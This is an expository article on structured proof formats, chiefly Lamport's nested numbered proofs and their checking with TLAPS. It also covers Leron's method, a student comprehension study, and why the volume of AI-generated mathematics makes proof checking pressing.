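# Structured proof formats: writing informal proofs so that they are easier to check

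## Why prose proofs are slow to check, and what a format can change

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes a statement from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A proof format is a set of rules for laying out an argument, such as numbering the steps or requiring each step to list the earlier steps it uses. The same argument can be written as paragraphs, as a numbered outline with the details indented under each line, or as a computer file. A mistake can survive in any of these formats, but the format affects how much work a reader must do to find it.

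Most proofs are informal. People write them in natural language and ordinary notation, and a reader judges whether the argument holds. A formal proof uses a formal language whose grammar is so strict that a program can check every inference. People write and check formal proofs in a program called a proof assistant. The one that comes up most often today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

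Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give two reasons why formal proofs are so much easier to check than prose proofs. Each step has exactly one interpretation, and the proof consists of units with explicit premises and conclusions, so a checker can check each unit separately. Structured formats for informal proofs are meant to provide some of these benefits without a formal language.

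### What checking consists of

To check an informal proof, the reader has to find the facts that each claim depends on, check that they are available at that point (the author has already proved them, or has assumed them and the assumption is still in force), and check that they are enough to prove the claim.

Suppose a proof contains the sentence "Since n² is even, n is even." To check it, the reader has to find where the author showed that n² is even, make sure that n still stands for the same number, and see that n cannot be odd because odd numbers have odd squares. Now suppose the author had written "Even numbers have even squares, so n is even." The conclusion is still true, but the reason given is the converse of what the step needs. This step has a gap, which means that the stated reasons do not establish the stated claim, whether or not the claim is true.

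Only the last part of the job, checking that the facts suffice, requires mathematical judgement. The rest is bookkeeping, and in ordinary prose the reader does most of it. This hardly matters in a short proof, but Barkallah and colleagues point out that a checker who cannot break a long proof into parts has to hold all of it in working memory and follow long chains of dependence through it.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, is probably the best-known example of a proof that was hard to check. It combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculation. According to The Indian Express, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years but could not certify the whole proof. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

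### Three obstacles in ordinary prose

In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Leslie Lamport (2011) observes that mathematicians stopped writing formulas as prose long ago but still write proofs much as they did in the 17th century. Lamport, a computer scientist, came to the subject by proving algorithms correct, where one overlooked detail can mean a serious bug. He names three things that readers of a prose proof have to work out for themselves.

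The wording of a prose proof can leave the function of a sentence unclear. In "The sequence converges. It is increasing and bounded above," the second sentence may be the reason for the first, since every increasing sequence of real numbers with an upper bound converges. The reader should then look back for the proof of the bound. Or the second sentence may be a new assertion, and the reader should look ahead for a proof, though there may be none if the author thinks it obvious.

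Prose also tends to leave out which facts a step uses. "Hence f attains a maximum on K" rests on the continuity of f, on K being compact (for a set of real numbers, closed and bounded) and nonempty, and on a theorem that combines these facts. From "hence", the reader learns only that the reasons lie somewhere earlier. If the author proved continuity eleven pages back, and only on a smaller set than K, a reader working from memory will probably not notice. If every fact had a name, or even just a number, the author could cite the ones each step uses.

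The last obstacle is that prose has no regular mark for the end of a scope, the part of a proof in which an assumption or a name holds. In "Suppose n is even. Then n² is divisible by 4. Let d be a divisor of n," it is unclear whether n is still assumed to be even in the last sentence. Authors rely on paragraph breaks and on phrases such as "in either case" to show where a scope ends. If the proof goes on to a conclusion about every n, the reader must go back and check whether any step in between used the evenness.

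Lamport observes that an extra sentence of explanation helps at the point where it stands, but makes a prose proof longer and its overall argument harder to follow. This helps explain why authors do not simply add more detail. A format that puts the detail underneath the claim it supports, where a reader can skip it, avoids most of this problem. Lamport cautions that structure makes it possible to avoid errors, but making it likely still takes hard work. A layout can make clear what a sentence is for, which facts it uses and which assumptions are in force, but the reasons given may still be insufficient.

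### Dependency graphs

Once the facts in a proof have names, a reader can draw a dependency graph, a diagram of how the statements depend on each other. If Lemma 2 uses Lemma 1, and the theorem uses both, the graph has three nodes and three arrows. A referee who finds an error in Lemma 1 can see at once that Lemma 2 and the theorem are also in doubt.

The order of the pages does not show which results depend on which. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, notes that a calculation in an appendix may support a theorem in the main text, and that several results may reuse one construction. In her graphs, an arrow from u to v means that the given proof of v uses u; another proof of v might not need u. (Some authors draw the arrows the other way, from a statement to the facts it invokes.) In either convention, the arrows must never lead from a statement back to itself,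 because then the proof would be circular.

### Scoring a grader

A grader is the person or model that decides whether a proof is correct. Graders can miss errors or report errors that are not there. Recall is the share of real errors that the grader finds, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real.

Suppose a proof has 4 errors, and a grader reports 5, of which 3 are real. The grader's recall is 3/4 because it missed one error, and its precision is 3/5 because two of its reports are false. Somebody will spend time checking those two. Neither number means much alone. If the proof has 20 steps and a grader flags every one, its recall is perfect but its precision is 4/20. Anyone who claims that a format improves grading has to show that it does well on both measures, or at least state which one it makes worse.

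### From prose to Lean

Formats differ in how much of the bookkeeping the author writes down, and in how much judgement remains for the reader. Roughly in order, from ordinary prose towards a fully formal proof:

- Uri Leron's structural method, which he proposed in *Structuring Mathematical Proofs* (1983), arranges a proof in levels, with the main idea in a short passage at the top and the supporting arguments below it.
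- The two-column proof of school geometry puts each statement on the left and the reason for it on the right.
- Lamport's structured proofs consist of numbered steps, each with its own proof, which may again consist of numbered steps, to any depth.
- A pseudo-formal proof, the format that Barkallah and colleagues propose, stays in natural language but divides the argument into modules with declared premises, conclusions and dependencies, so that a model can check each module separately.
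- A blueprint links every informal definition and lemma to its counterpart in a formal proof and shows them all in a dependency graph.
- Natural deduction, a system of logic that dates from the 1930s, admits only a fixed stock of inference rules and marks where each assumption begins and ends.
- Full formalization puts the entire proof into the language of a proof assistant, which then checks it.

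The order is rough because the formats serve different purposes. Natural deduction is fully formal, but people mostly use it by hand and for short arguments in logic. A blueprint accompanies a formalization, and its prose can be as loose as any other.

Of the formats listed, Leron's is the one that changes the order of the ideas more than the notation. Authors usually write a proof from the hypotheses forward, so objects appear before the reader knows what they are for. Leron starts from the top level. For the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, the top level might read, "Given any finite list of primes, we construct a whole number greater than 1 that none of them divides. Any prime factor of that number is missing from the list." The next level gives the number, which is the product of the primes on the list plus 1, and shows that dividing it by any of those primes leaves remainder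 1. The reader therefore knows what the construction has to achieve before seeing it. The method was meant for communication, and it does not force an author to name facts or close scopes.

Formal proofs, at the far end of the list, don't require the reader to judge any inferences, but they take a lot of work to write. Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries are far from covering modern research mathematics, and that formalizing a research result can take experts months or years even with substantial AI assistance.

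### Why the matter has become pressing

For most of the history of mathematics, writing a proof took longer than refereeing it. AI systems have changed this. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that tests whether AI can produce checkable proofs at research level. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. On September 21, OpenAI claimed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model whose training began on August 28 had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

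The bulk release came on October 6. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had put to the model. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One referee spending a week on each manuscript would need almost fourteen years to check them all.

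A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated a central argument and, with it, the construction on which two derivative papers relied. The three papers formed a dependency graph, so nobody had to read the two derivative ones closely to know that they were in trouble. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in part to make hypotheses and dependencies clearer. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts close to his field. Seven struck him as relevant, and only one had a Lean verification. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results in the whole release have a formalization, which leaves somebody to check the rest by reading the prose.

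The checker may be another model. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many of his colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. A chart with his post sorts papers on the preprint server arXiv by whether a counterexample to one of their claims turned up. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had a major error, one that forces the author to rework a central claim. Among 137 papers from August and September, two did (1.46%).

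Two papers are thin evidence that AI graders do well enough on ordinary prose to make a special format unnecessary. A search for counterexamples can only catch false claims, so it misses every gap in the proof of a true one. There is also older evidence that models prove better than they grade. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, graded olympiad proofs correctly only half the time.

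In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said that it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a mathematician's commentary, gives the length as some 250,000 pages. Formalization at this scale is therefore possible, at least for a laboratory with a frontier model, and the kernel can check a proof too long for any person to read. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

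Some mathematicians and computer scientists think this whole line of effort is misdirected. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it and absorbing it into their own work, all of which takes limited human attention. They call the October release industrial pollution. Their paper is a polemic and contains no measurements, and a machine-checked proof is worth having even if nobody has understood it. But they are right that attention is the scarce resource, and the case for proof formats rests on the same premise.

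A grader could refuse to look at a proof, especially one from an AI system, until it is written in numbered steps, in modules or with links to Lean. Whether grading then takes less work and produces fewer errors is an empirical question. An author who must justify every step can still cite a lemma that does not quite fit, and one who must declare premises can include a premise that nobody has proved. The proof would then still have gaps that the format does not expose.

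## How Lamport's structured proofs work

In *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport (1993) presented his format of nested, numbered steps as a refinement of natural deduction for ordinary mathematics. He revised the format in 2011, after helping to design a formal language for machine-checked proofs. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) recalls that he devised it because his algorithms had become too complicated for proofs written in the usual mathematical manner to ensure that every detail was right.

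### Numbering a four-sentence proof

Lamport's 2011 example is a corollary from *Calculus*, Michael Spivak's textbook for first-year students: if f′(x) > 0 for every x in an interval, then f is increasing on that interval. The derivative f′(x) is the slope of the graph of f at x, and "increasing" means that f(a) < f(b) whenever a < b. The proof depends on the Mean Value Theorem. If a function has a derivative everywhere between a and b and no jumps at a or b, the theorem guarantees a point in between where the slope equals that of the straight line joining the two ends of the graph.

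Spivak's proof has four sentences. In close paraphrase, with (a, b) for the numbers strictly between a and b:

> Let a and b be points of the interval with a < b. Then some x in (a, b) satisfies f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). Since f′ is positive throughout (a, b), this quotient is positive. Since b − a is also positive, f(b) > f(a).

To structure the proof, number the assertions and write a reason under each. The third sentence contains two assertions, so there are five steps:

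```
1. Let a and b be points of the interval with a < b.
   Proof: ?
2. Some x in (a, b) has f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).
   Proof: step 1, the hypothesis and the Mean Value Theorem.
3. Every x in (a, b) has f′(x) > 0.
   Proof: the hypothesis and step 1.
4. (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0.
   Proof: steps 2 and 3.
5. f(b) > f(a).
   Proof: step 4, and b − a > 0 by step 1.
```

Apart from the remark that b − a is positive, Spivak's text contains none of these reasons.

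Step 1 cannot be proved. An author who chooses points a and b with a < b must show that the interval contains two different points. The corollary does not guarantee this, because Spivak's definition allows an interval with a single point or none. If the interval contains only the number 3, for example, no such a and b exist, so step 1 is false. The corollary still holds for such an interval, since it has no pair of points at which f could fail to increase.

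The proof also has a gap at the end. Step 5 is about two points, the corollary is about the whole interval, and no sentence connects them. To prevent this, Lamport requires the last step of every proof to be the statement being proved, written as "Q.E.D." instead of repeated in full. Since f(b) > f(a) is not the corollary, the proof cannot stop at step 5.

The complaint about step 1 is weaker than the one about the missing last line, which is a gap however one reads the proof. Mathematicians usually take "let a and b be points" to mean "take any such pair, if there is one", and Lamport grants that a mathematician who reads the whole proof will see that the two points need not exist. He objects that a beginner has to finish the proof to find out why its first sentence is legitimate.

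### Repairing step 1 and expanding step 2

To fix both problems, step 1 should read "It suffices to assume that a and b are points of the interval with a < b, and to prove that f(b) > f(a)." This follows from the definition of an increasing function. The new step makes no claim about how many points the interval has. If there is only one, no a and b satisfy the assumptions, so there is nothing to prove.

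Lamport advises authors to check that their reasons are complete by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. The child would ask, for example, why step 2 follows from the Mean Value Theorem. The theorem requires the function to be differentiable on (a, b), meaning that it has a derivative at every point there, and continuous (roughly, without jumps) on [a, b], which is (a, b) together with its endpoints. The corollary gives a derivative but does not mention continuity. Continuity follows from another theorem, that every differentiable function is continuous, which Spivak states 36 pages before the Mean Value Theorem. Neither Spivak's four sentences nor the five steps mention that theorem.

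With step 2 expanded, and the name I for the interval, the proof looks like this:

```
1. It suffices to assume  1. a and b are in I
                          2. a < b
   and to prove f(b) > f(a).
   Proof: the definition of "increasing".
2. Some x in (a, b) has f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).
   2.1. f has a derivative at every point of [a, b].
        Proof: 1:1, since f is differentiable on I.
   2.2. f is continuous on [a, b].
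        Proof: 2.1, since differentiable functions are continuous.
   2.3. Q.E.D.
        Proof: 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem.
3. Every x in (a, b) has f′(x) > 0.
   Proof: the hypothesis and 1:1.
4. (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) > 0.
   Proof: steps 2 and 3.
5. Q.E.D.
   Proof: 1:2 gives b − a > 0, so step 4 gives f(b) > f(a).
```

Assumptions have numbers too. In the notation of the 1993 paper, 1:2 is the second assumption introduced in step 1, while 2.1 is the first step in the proof of step 2.

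To keep the continuity argument out of the main text of a prose proof, an author would have to make it a separate lemma. Lamport objects that doing this for every such detail would bury the interesting results among small lemmas.

### How each kind of step changes the goal and the context

Chaudhuri, Doligez and colleagues (2008), in *A TLA+ Proof System*, give these constructs exact rules. (Lamport is one of the paper's four authors.) At every point in a proof there is a goal, which is the statement that the author still has to prove, and a context, which consists of the facts, definitions and names that the author may use there. Each kind of step changes the goal or the context in a fixed way:

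| Step | What the author must prove under it | What changes for later steps in the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Simple assertion F | F | F joins the context |
| ASSUME A PROVE B | B, with A in the context | "A implies B" joins the context, but A does not |
| SUFFICES ASSUME A PROVE B | The old goal, with "A implies B" in the context | A joins the context, and the goal becomes B |
| PICK x with P(x) | Some x with P(x) exists | The name x and the fact P(x) join the context |
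| CASE F | The current goal, with F in the context | "F implies the goal" joins the context |
| Q.E.D. | The current goal | The list ends |

Steps 2, 3 and 4 of the example are simple assertions, which are the most common kind of step.

An ASSUME/PROVE step opens a scope that closes when the step's proof ends. The author could have used one to prove the corollary. Step 1 would then be "ASSUME a and b are in I and a < b, PROVE f(b) > f(a)", the old steps 2 to 5 would become its substeps, and a new step 2 would read "Q.E.D., by step 1 and the definition of increasing". This version is correct, but it puts the whole argument one level deeper, under a top level with only two steps.

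SUFFICES avoids the extra level by swapping where a statement is proved and where it is used. TLAPS's *TLA+ proof constructs*, the documentation of the program that checks proofs in Lamport's formal language TLA+, compares the two forms. The author proves an ordinary assertion in the proof underneath it and uses it in the steps that follow. With SUFFICES, the author uses the statement in the proof underneath to establish the old goal, then proves the statement in the steps that follow. So a and b have no meaning inside the proof of step 1 but are available from step 2 onwards. A proof by contradiction of a statement F begins the same way, with "SUFFICES ASSUME not-F, PROVE FALSE".

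PICK names something whose existence the author has already proved. If the author expands step 4 of the example, it needs a PICK, because step 2 proves that an x with the right slope exists but doesn't name one. Step 4.1 would be "Pick x in (a, b) with f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a)", with step 2 as its proof. Step 4.2 would be the Q.E.D., which follows because f′(x) is positive by step 3. The first version of step 1 was in effect a PICK for which no existence proof was possible.

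CASE is short for an ASSUME/PROVE in which the statement to prove is the current goal. To prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n, an author can write "CASE n is even", then "CASE n is odd", and then a Q.E.D. step that cites both. The proof of the Q.E.D. step has to show that the cases cover every possibility. If the cases were n > 0 and n < 0, that proof would fail because neither case includes n = 0.

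The Q.E.D. step is also the best place to start checking. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend listing the steps without their proofs and proving only the Q.E.D. step at first. If the steps do not imply the goal, the author learns this before trying to prove them. A referee checking by hand can also start with the Q.E.D. step, and if steps 1 to 4 do not together imply the corollary, the referee does not need to read their proofs.

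### Step numbers and scope

In Lamport's format, step 3.3.4 is the fourth step in the proof of step 3.3, which is the third step in the proof of step 3. When proving 3.3.4, the author may cite the earlier steps in the same list (3.3.1 to 3.3.3) and in each enclosing list (3.1 and 3.2, and 1 and 2). The author cannot cite steps 3 and 3.3, because they are still being proved and the citation would be circular.

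Assumptions follow a similar rule. According to *Structured Proof*, a chapter of course notes from the University of British Columbia that adapts the format, an assumption is available in every step whose number begins with the number of the step that introduced it. The theorem counts as a step with an empty number, so its assumptions are available everywhere. The exception is SUFFICES, whose assumptions hold in the rest of its list of steps.

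The proof of step 3.3.4 cannot cite step 2.4.1, because step 2.4.1 may depend on an assumption that doesn't hold there. Suppose step 2.4 is "ASSUME n is even, PROVE n² is divisible by 4", and step 2.4.1 is "n is twice a whole number". Step 2.4.1 is true inside the proof of 2.4 because n is even there. If the author cites it inside the proof of 3.3.4, where n can be any whole number, the proof could conclude that every square is divisible by 4, which is false for 9. The same problem can arise whenever step 2 or step 2.4 introduces an assumption, as a CASE step also does. If neither does, the citation may be logically harmless, but Lamport still forbids it because it makes the proof harder to read. An author who needs the fact in both places has to move it up, for instance to the top level before step 3, and prove it there without the assumption.

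Step numbers get long in deep proofs. In 1993, Lamport wrote that his proofs often went more than six levels deep, and that telling 3.1.1.1.1.2 from 3.1.1.1.2 soon strains the eyes. His short form keeps only the level and the last number, so 3.3.4 becomes ⟨3⟩4 (level 3, step 4). Many steps in a long proof can share the name ⟨3⟩4, but references to it are unambiguous because a step can be cited only inside the proof of its parent, and that proof has only one fourth step. ⟨3⟩4 therefore always refers to the most recent step with that name.

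The short form also makes the bad citation impossible to write. The proof of 3.3.4 cannot cite 2.4.1 by its short name, ⟨3⟩1, because there ⟨3⟩1 means 3.3.1. But a short number does not show where the step is in the proof. Lamport's *The pfnum Program* describes a renumbering tool that can use long numbers for the upper levels and short ones below, as a compromise.

Several steps in a structured proof can cite the same earlier step, so the citations form a dependency graph, as *Structured Proof* points out. By contrast, a natural-deduction proof written as a tree has to repeat the shared part each time it is used.

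### How much detail to give

The lowest-level steps of a structured proof, its leaves, have proofs written in plain sentences. Lamport's rule of thumb in the 1993 paper is to expand a proof until the lowest statements are obvious, and then expand it by one more level. He thinks most errors come from stopping the expansion too early. In the later paper, he lets the amount of detail depend on the proof's purpose. A proof meant to convince someone else needs as much detail as that reader requires. An author who wants to be certain that the theorem is true should expand every statement that leaves the slightest doubt, because people who believe a theorem tend to miss the gaps in its proof.

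Most mathematicians would have called step 2 of the example obvious, but expanding it by one level revealed the theorem about continuity. Step 3 is also worth expanding. The hypothesis is that f′ is positive on I, so the step requires every point of (a, b) to be in I. This is true because I is an interval, but the proof leaves this out.

The omission matters because the corollary is false for sets with gaps. Suppose the set consists of the numbers between 0 and 1 and the numbers between 2 and 3, and f(x) is x on the first piece and x − 10 on the second. The slope is 1 everywhere, but f falls from 0.5 at x = 0.5 to −7.5 at x = 2.5. Lamport raises this point and says that whether the author should mention it depends on the reader.

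Lamport does not accept "this case is similar to the previous one" as the proof of a step. The writer has to find the general statement that covers both cases and make it a separate step. Chains of equalities or inequalities, with a short reason beside each link, are fine. On paper they work only at the lowest level of the proof, because there is no good way to print a nested proof beneath a single link.

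Lamport recommends proof sketches for readers who want the idea without the details. A proof sketch is a short informal explanation between a statement and its proof, and it can appear at any level of the proof. In his 1993 example, a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the sketch is to write the root as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and then show that 2 divides both m and n. The sketch does not count as part of the proof, so a grader should not accept it in place of a missing step.

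Both papers treat hypertext as the natural medium for structured proofs. A reader would first see only the theorem, click to see the top-level steps, and open the proof of any step that seemed doubtful. On paper, the reader skips indented lines instead, which is less convenient. For printed journals, Lamport suggested that authors keep two versions: a detailed one for themselves, the referees and interested colleagues, and a shorter one for publication, with the lowest levels written as ordinary paragraphs.

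### Checking structured proofs with TLAPS

TLA+ is a language for specifying computer systems and stating what they should do. Its original version had no way to write proofs. In *TLA+ Version 2*, Lamport calls the proof constructs the major new feature of the current version and refers readers to the 1993 paper for the style. The proof language uses the keywords in the table above, and a leaf proof is either OBVIOUS or BY followed by a list of facts and definitions.

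TLAPS reads such a proof, turns each leaf into a separate proof obligation (a goal together with the context available at that point), and passes the obligations to automatic provers. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the first version used Zenon and Isabelle, and that Isabelle also rechecked the proofs Zenon found. Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove that the theorem is provable if the provers establish every leaf obligation and the author has omitted no subproof. An author may leave out a subproof while still working on the proof, but logically this amounts to adding an assumption to the theorem.

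Their running example is Cantor's theorem, which states that if a function f assigns to every element x of a set S a subset f[x] of S, then some subset of S is not assigned to any element. They first wrote the claim as a single step followed by Q.E.D. The provers verified the Q.E.D. but ran out of time on the claim when it was marked OBVIOUS. The proof had to supply the unassigned subset, so they defined T as the set of all z in S that do not belong to f[z]. The system then accepted OBVIOUS as the proof that no f[x] equals T. Two further levels, with one case for x in T and another for x outside T, were only for human readers. What counts as obvious thus depends on the checker. These provers needed the definition of T, while a student might also need the case analysis.

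By default, TLAPS hides previously proved facts from the provers unless the author cites them, so the check usually fails if the author forgets to cite a needed fact. A person reading the same step on paper might supply the missing fact from memory without noticing.

The hypertext viewer exists too, and *The TLA+ Toolbox* (2019) shows it displaying a proof with the lower levels folded away, the steps that TLAPS has proved in green and those on which it failed in red. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a system that writes TLA+ proofs with the help of language models.

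Lamport also formalized Spivak's corollary and had TLAPS check the proof. The definitions of intervals, limits, continuity and the derivative took 19 lines. The file states the Mean Value Theorem and the continuity theorem without proving them. It also assumes five simple facts about real numbers, such as x − x = 0, because TLAPS had no special support for real numbers at the time.

### Errors that survive in a structured proof

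Someone who knows no calculus can check that every step of a structured proof has a proof, that every list of steps ends in Q.E.D., and that every cited step or assumption is in scope. The layout makes these things visible, and a program could check them too. A mathematician or a prover still has to check that the cited facts are true, that they are the right ones, and that they are enough to prove the step.

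Lamport's warning that the format alone will not eliminate errors applies to his own examples. In the expanded proof of Spivak's corollary, step 2.3 cites 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem, but not assumption 1:2, which says that a < b. The theorem needs this assumption because the quotient would be 0/0 if a = b. Lamport's printed version has the same omission, although an earlier draft of the step in the same paper cites the assumption. Spivak's statement of the theorem also leaves out a < b, so comparing the step with the textbook will not reveal the omission. The formal version for TLAPS includes a < b among the theorem's hypotheses, cites it in the corresponding step, and adds a step showing that the points between a and b belong to I.

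The 1993 paper gives the wrong reason for a step in its proof about the square root of 2. Step ⟨1⟩1 has two parts: m and n have no common divisor, and the supposed root r equals m/n. A later step claims that (m/n)² = 2 and cites part 1 as the reason. In *How to refer to steps in TLAPS proofs?*, Paul (2019) asked the TLA+ mailing list how the absence of a common divisor could imply this. Stephan Merz, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, replied that the reason should be part 2 together with the assumption that r² = 2, and that nobody had checked this proof by machine. Paul could ask such a precise question because the proof named its reason, but the mistake had been in print for 26 years.

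## What structured proofs do for the people who write and read them

Lamport's evidence that structured proofs prevent mistakes is mostly his own experience as an author. His best-known case concerns the Schroeder-Bernstein theorem. It states that if there are one-to-one functions (functions that never send two elements to the same element) from a set A into a set B and from B into A, then some one-to-one function matches the elements of A with all the elements of B.

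In the early 1970s, Lamport wanted to prove this theorem to an introductory mathematics class. He took the simplest proof he could find, half a page in John Kelley's textbook *General Topology*, and added explanations for beginners. After writing five pages, he realized that Kelley's proof was wrong. About twenty years later, he needed a convincing but incorrect proof for a lecture on his format, so he went back to Kelley's. He read it repeatedly and could find nothing wrong, but within minutes of starting to rewrite it as a structured proof, he found the error again.

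### The error in Kelley's proof

Lamport left readers to find the error, but Ayala-Rincón and Silva, in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*, quote Kelley's proof and explain what is wrong with it. Kelley starts with a function f from A into B and a function g from B into A. He calls x an ancestor of y if applying f and g in turn, starting from x, eventually produces y. He divides A into the points with an even number of ancestors, an odd number and infinitely many, and divides B in the same way. He then asks the reader to "observe" that f maps the even part of A onto the odd part of B. This seems obvious, because f(a) should have all the ancestors of a, plus a itself.

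This fails if applying f and g in turn can lead back to the starting point. Suppose A contains only a, B contains only b, f(a) = b and g(b) = a. Then g(f(a)) = a, so a is its own ancestor. Both a and b have exactly two ancestors, a and b, so both points belong to the even parts and the odd part of B is empty.

A structured version of the claim might look like this:

```
3. Assume a is in A and has an even number n of ancestors.
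   Prove  f(a) has an odd number of ancestors.
   3.1. The ancestors of f(a) are a and the ancestors of a.
        Proof: f is one-to-one.
   3.2. f(a) has n + 1 ancestors.
        Proof: 3.1, since a is not its own ancestor.
   3.3. Q.E.D.
        Proof: 3.2, since n is even.
```

The reason given for step 3.2 is false. Kelley's half-page proof leaves this reason out, so readers can't check it. But an author in a hurry could write only "by 3.1" under the step, and the error would remain in the structured proof.

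Kelley's theorem is true, of course, and even the function he constructs at the end is correct. A loop always has an even number of points, so all its points belong to the even parts, where Kelley's final function uses f. And f matches the A-points of a loop with its B-points perfectly well. Only the argument is wrong. Ayala-Rincón and Silva repair it by defining the ancestors of a point as a sequence, which one obtains by tracing the point backwards. In a loop the tracing never stops, so these points join the infinite part. (Their structured proof ends after its two cases, A and B disjoint or not disjoint, without the Q.E.D. step that Lamport requires.)

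### How much the anecdotes prove

The Kelley story is less clear evidence for the format than it first seems. Lamport first found the error while writing out every detail for students, without using structured proofs. The story therefore supports writing out the details at least as much as it supports numbering the steps.

The 2011 paper describes another case that supports this. A mathematician wrote to Lamport that he had looked for Kelley's error by writing a structured proof and had not found it. Lamport asked to see the proof. The mathematician found the error while typing up his handwritten version to send, though by then he had spent hours on it. Lamport concludes that the mathematician had to rewrite the proof for another reader before he could see the mistake.

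Lamport's work with the computer scientist Martín Abadi is better evidence, because neither of them was looking for a known error. Abadi had written conventional proofs for a joint paper, and the proofs had convinced them both. When they rewrote them in the structured style, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, though all the theorems were correct. In their next collaboration, they repeatedly sketched a proof on the blackboard, tried to write it in structured form and discovered that the conjecture was false. Since then, Lamport says, he has not believed a result without a careful structured proof.

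Still, the reports come from the format's inventor, who gives no count of the proofs, describes none of the mistakes and makes no comparison with equally patient authors who write in prose. His figure for how common such errors are is also weakly supported. In 1993 he wrote that as many as a third of papers in mathematical journals may contain incorrect theorems or proofs, but he called the evidence anecdotal and credited most of his information to the mathematician George Bergman. By the time of the talk covered in Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs*, he was attributing the figure to one small study and admitted that nobody knows the overall rate.

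Structured proofs also help authors even when there are no errors to find. If every step that uses an assumption cites it by label, an author who wants to weaken that assumption can search for the label and see which steps need a new proof.

### What students understood

Readers are harder to please than authors. Lamport reported in 1993 that people who check proofs for errors liked the style much more than prose, but people who wanted to skim were less happy. Ayala-Rincón and Silva describe a seminar where the speaker ran short of time while presenting the long proof of a lemma in type theory, so he or she explained only the upper-level steps and left the details in the slides. The audience commented that the indentation helped them tell the main steps from the substeps.

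*Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled experiment on Leron's format, which has the same name as Lamport's but works differently. Leron wrote in 1983 that he knew of no way to prove or disprove his claims for the format, but some mathematics educators later cited its benefits as established.

The researchers used two theorems. One states that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no solution except 0, and its proof uses familiar calculus. The other states that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The researchers call numbers that leave remainder 3 triadic and those that leave remainder 1 monadic. The ordinary, linear proof of the second theorem supposes that the only triadic primes are 3, p₂, …, pₙ and sets M = 4p₂⋯pₙ + 3. Neither 2 nor any triadic prime divides M, so all its prime factors are monadic. A product of monadic numbers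 is monadic, but M is triadic, a contradiction.

In Leron's version, the top level lists only the two properties that M must have. A passage between the levels explains why two more obvious choices for M fail. The next level defines M and checks the two properties, and the lemma about products comes last.

The researchers first interviewed twelve students in a pilot, which went badly. They thought this was partly because nobody had explained the format, so they gave six more students a written description beforehand. Five of the six complained that the proofs jumped around, as had nine of the twelve in the pilot. "By the time I got down here I forgot what 2c was," one student said. Students liked the opening summary when they already knew the method, as with the calculus proof, but some could not understand the summary of the prime-number proof until they had read the levels below it.

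For the main experiment, 300 mathematics students at leading US universities each read one of the two proofs online. The researchers randomly assigned them to the linear version, the structured version, or the structured version with a description of the format. The students then answered questions without access to the proof. The two structured groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. The table shows the share of correct answers.

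| Question | Calculus proof, linear | Calculus proof, structured | Prime-number proof, linear | Prime-number proof, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Adapt the method to another problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Say how a claim is justified or used | 85%, 85% | 88%, 80% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the idea to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

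Only two of the nine differences were statistically significant: the gain on the summary of the calculus proof and the loss on the example for the prime-number proof. The summary result (p = 0.043) is weak evidence given nine comparisons, although the other proof also shows a gain on the summary. The example question asked students which of two calculations with the primes 3, 7, 11 and 19 followed the steps of the proof. Fuller and colleagues think the linear version helped because it reads like a recipe once M has been introduced.

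For the prime-number proof, the justification question was about what the lemma about products is used for. Answering it comes closest to what a grader does. The structured group did worse on this question, 40% against 54%, though with 98 readers the difference could be due to chance.

Describing the format to students made it more popular but did not measurably improve their understanding. Of the students who received the description, 33 liked the format and 21 disliked it. Of those who did not, 20 liked it and 37 disliked it. The students without the description did slightly better on all but one of the questions.

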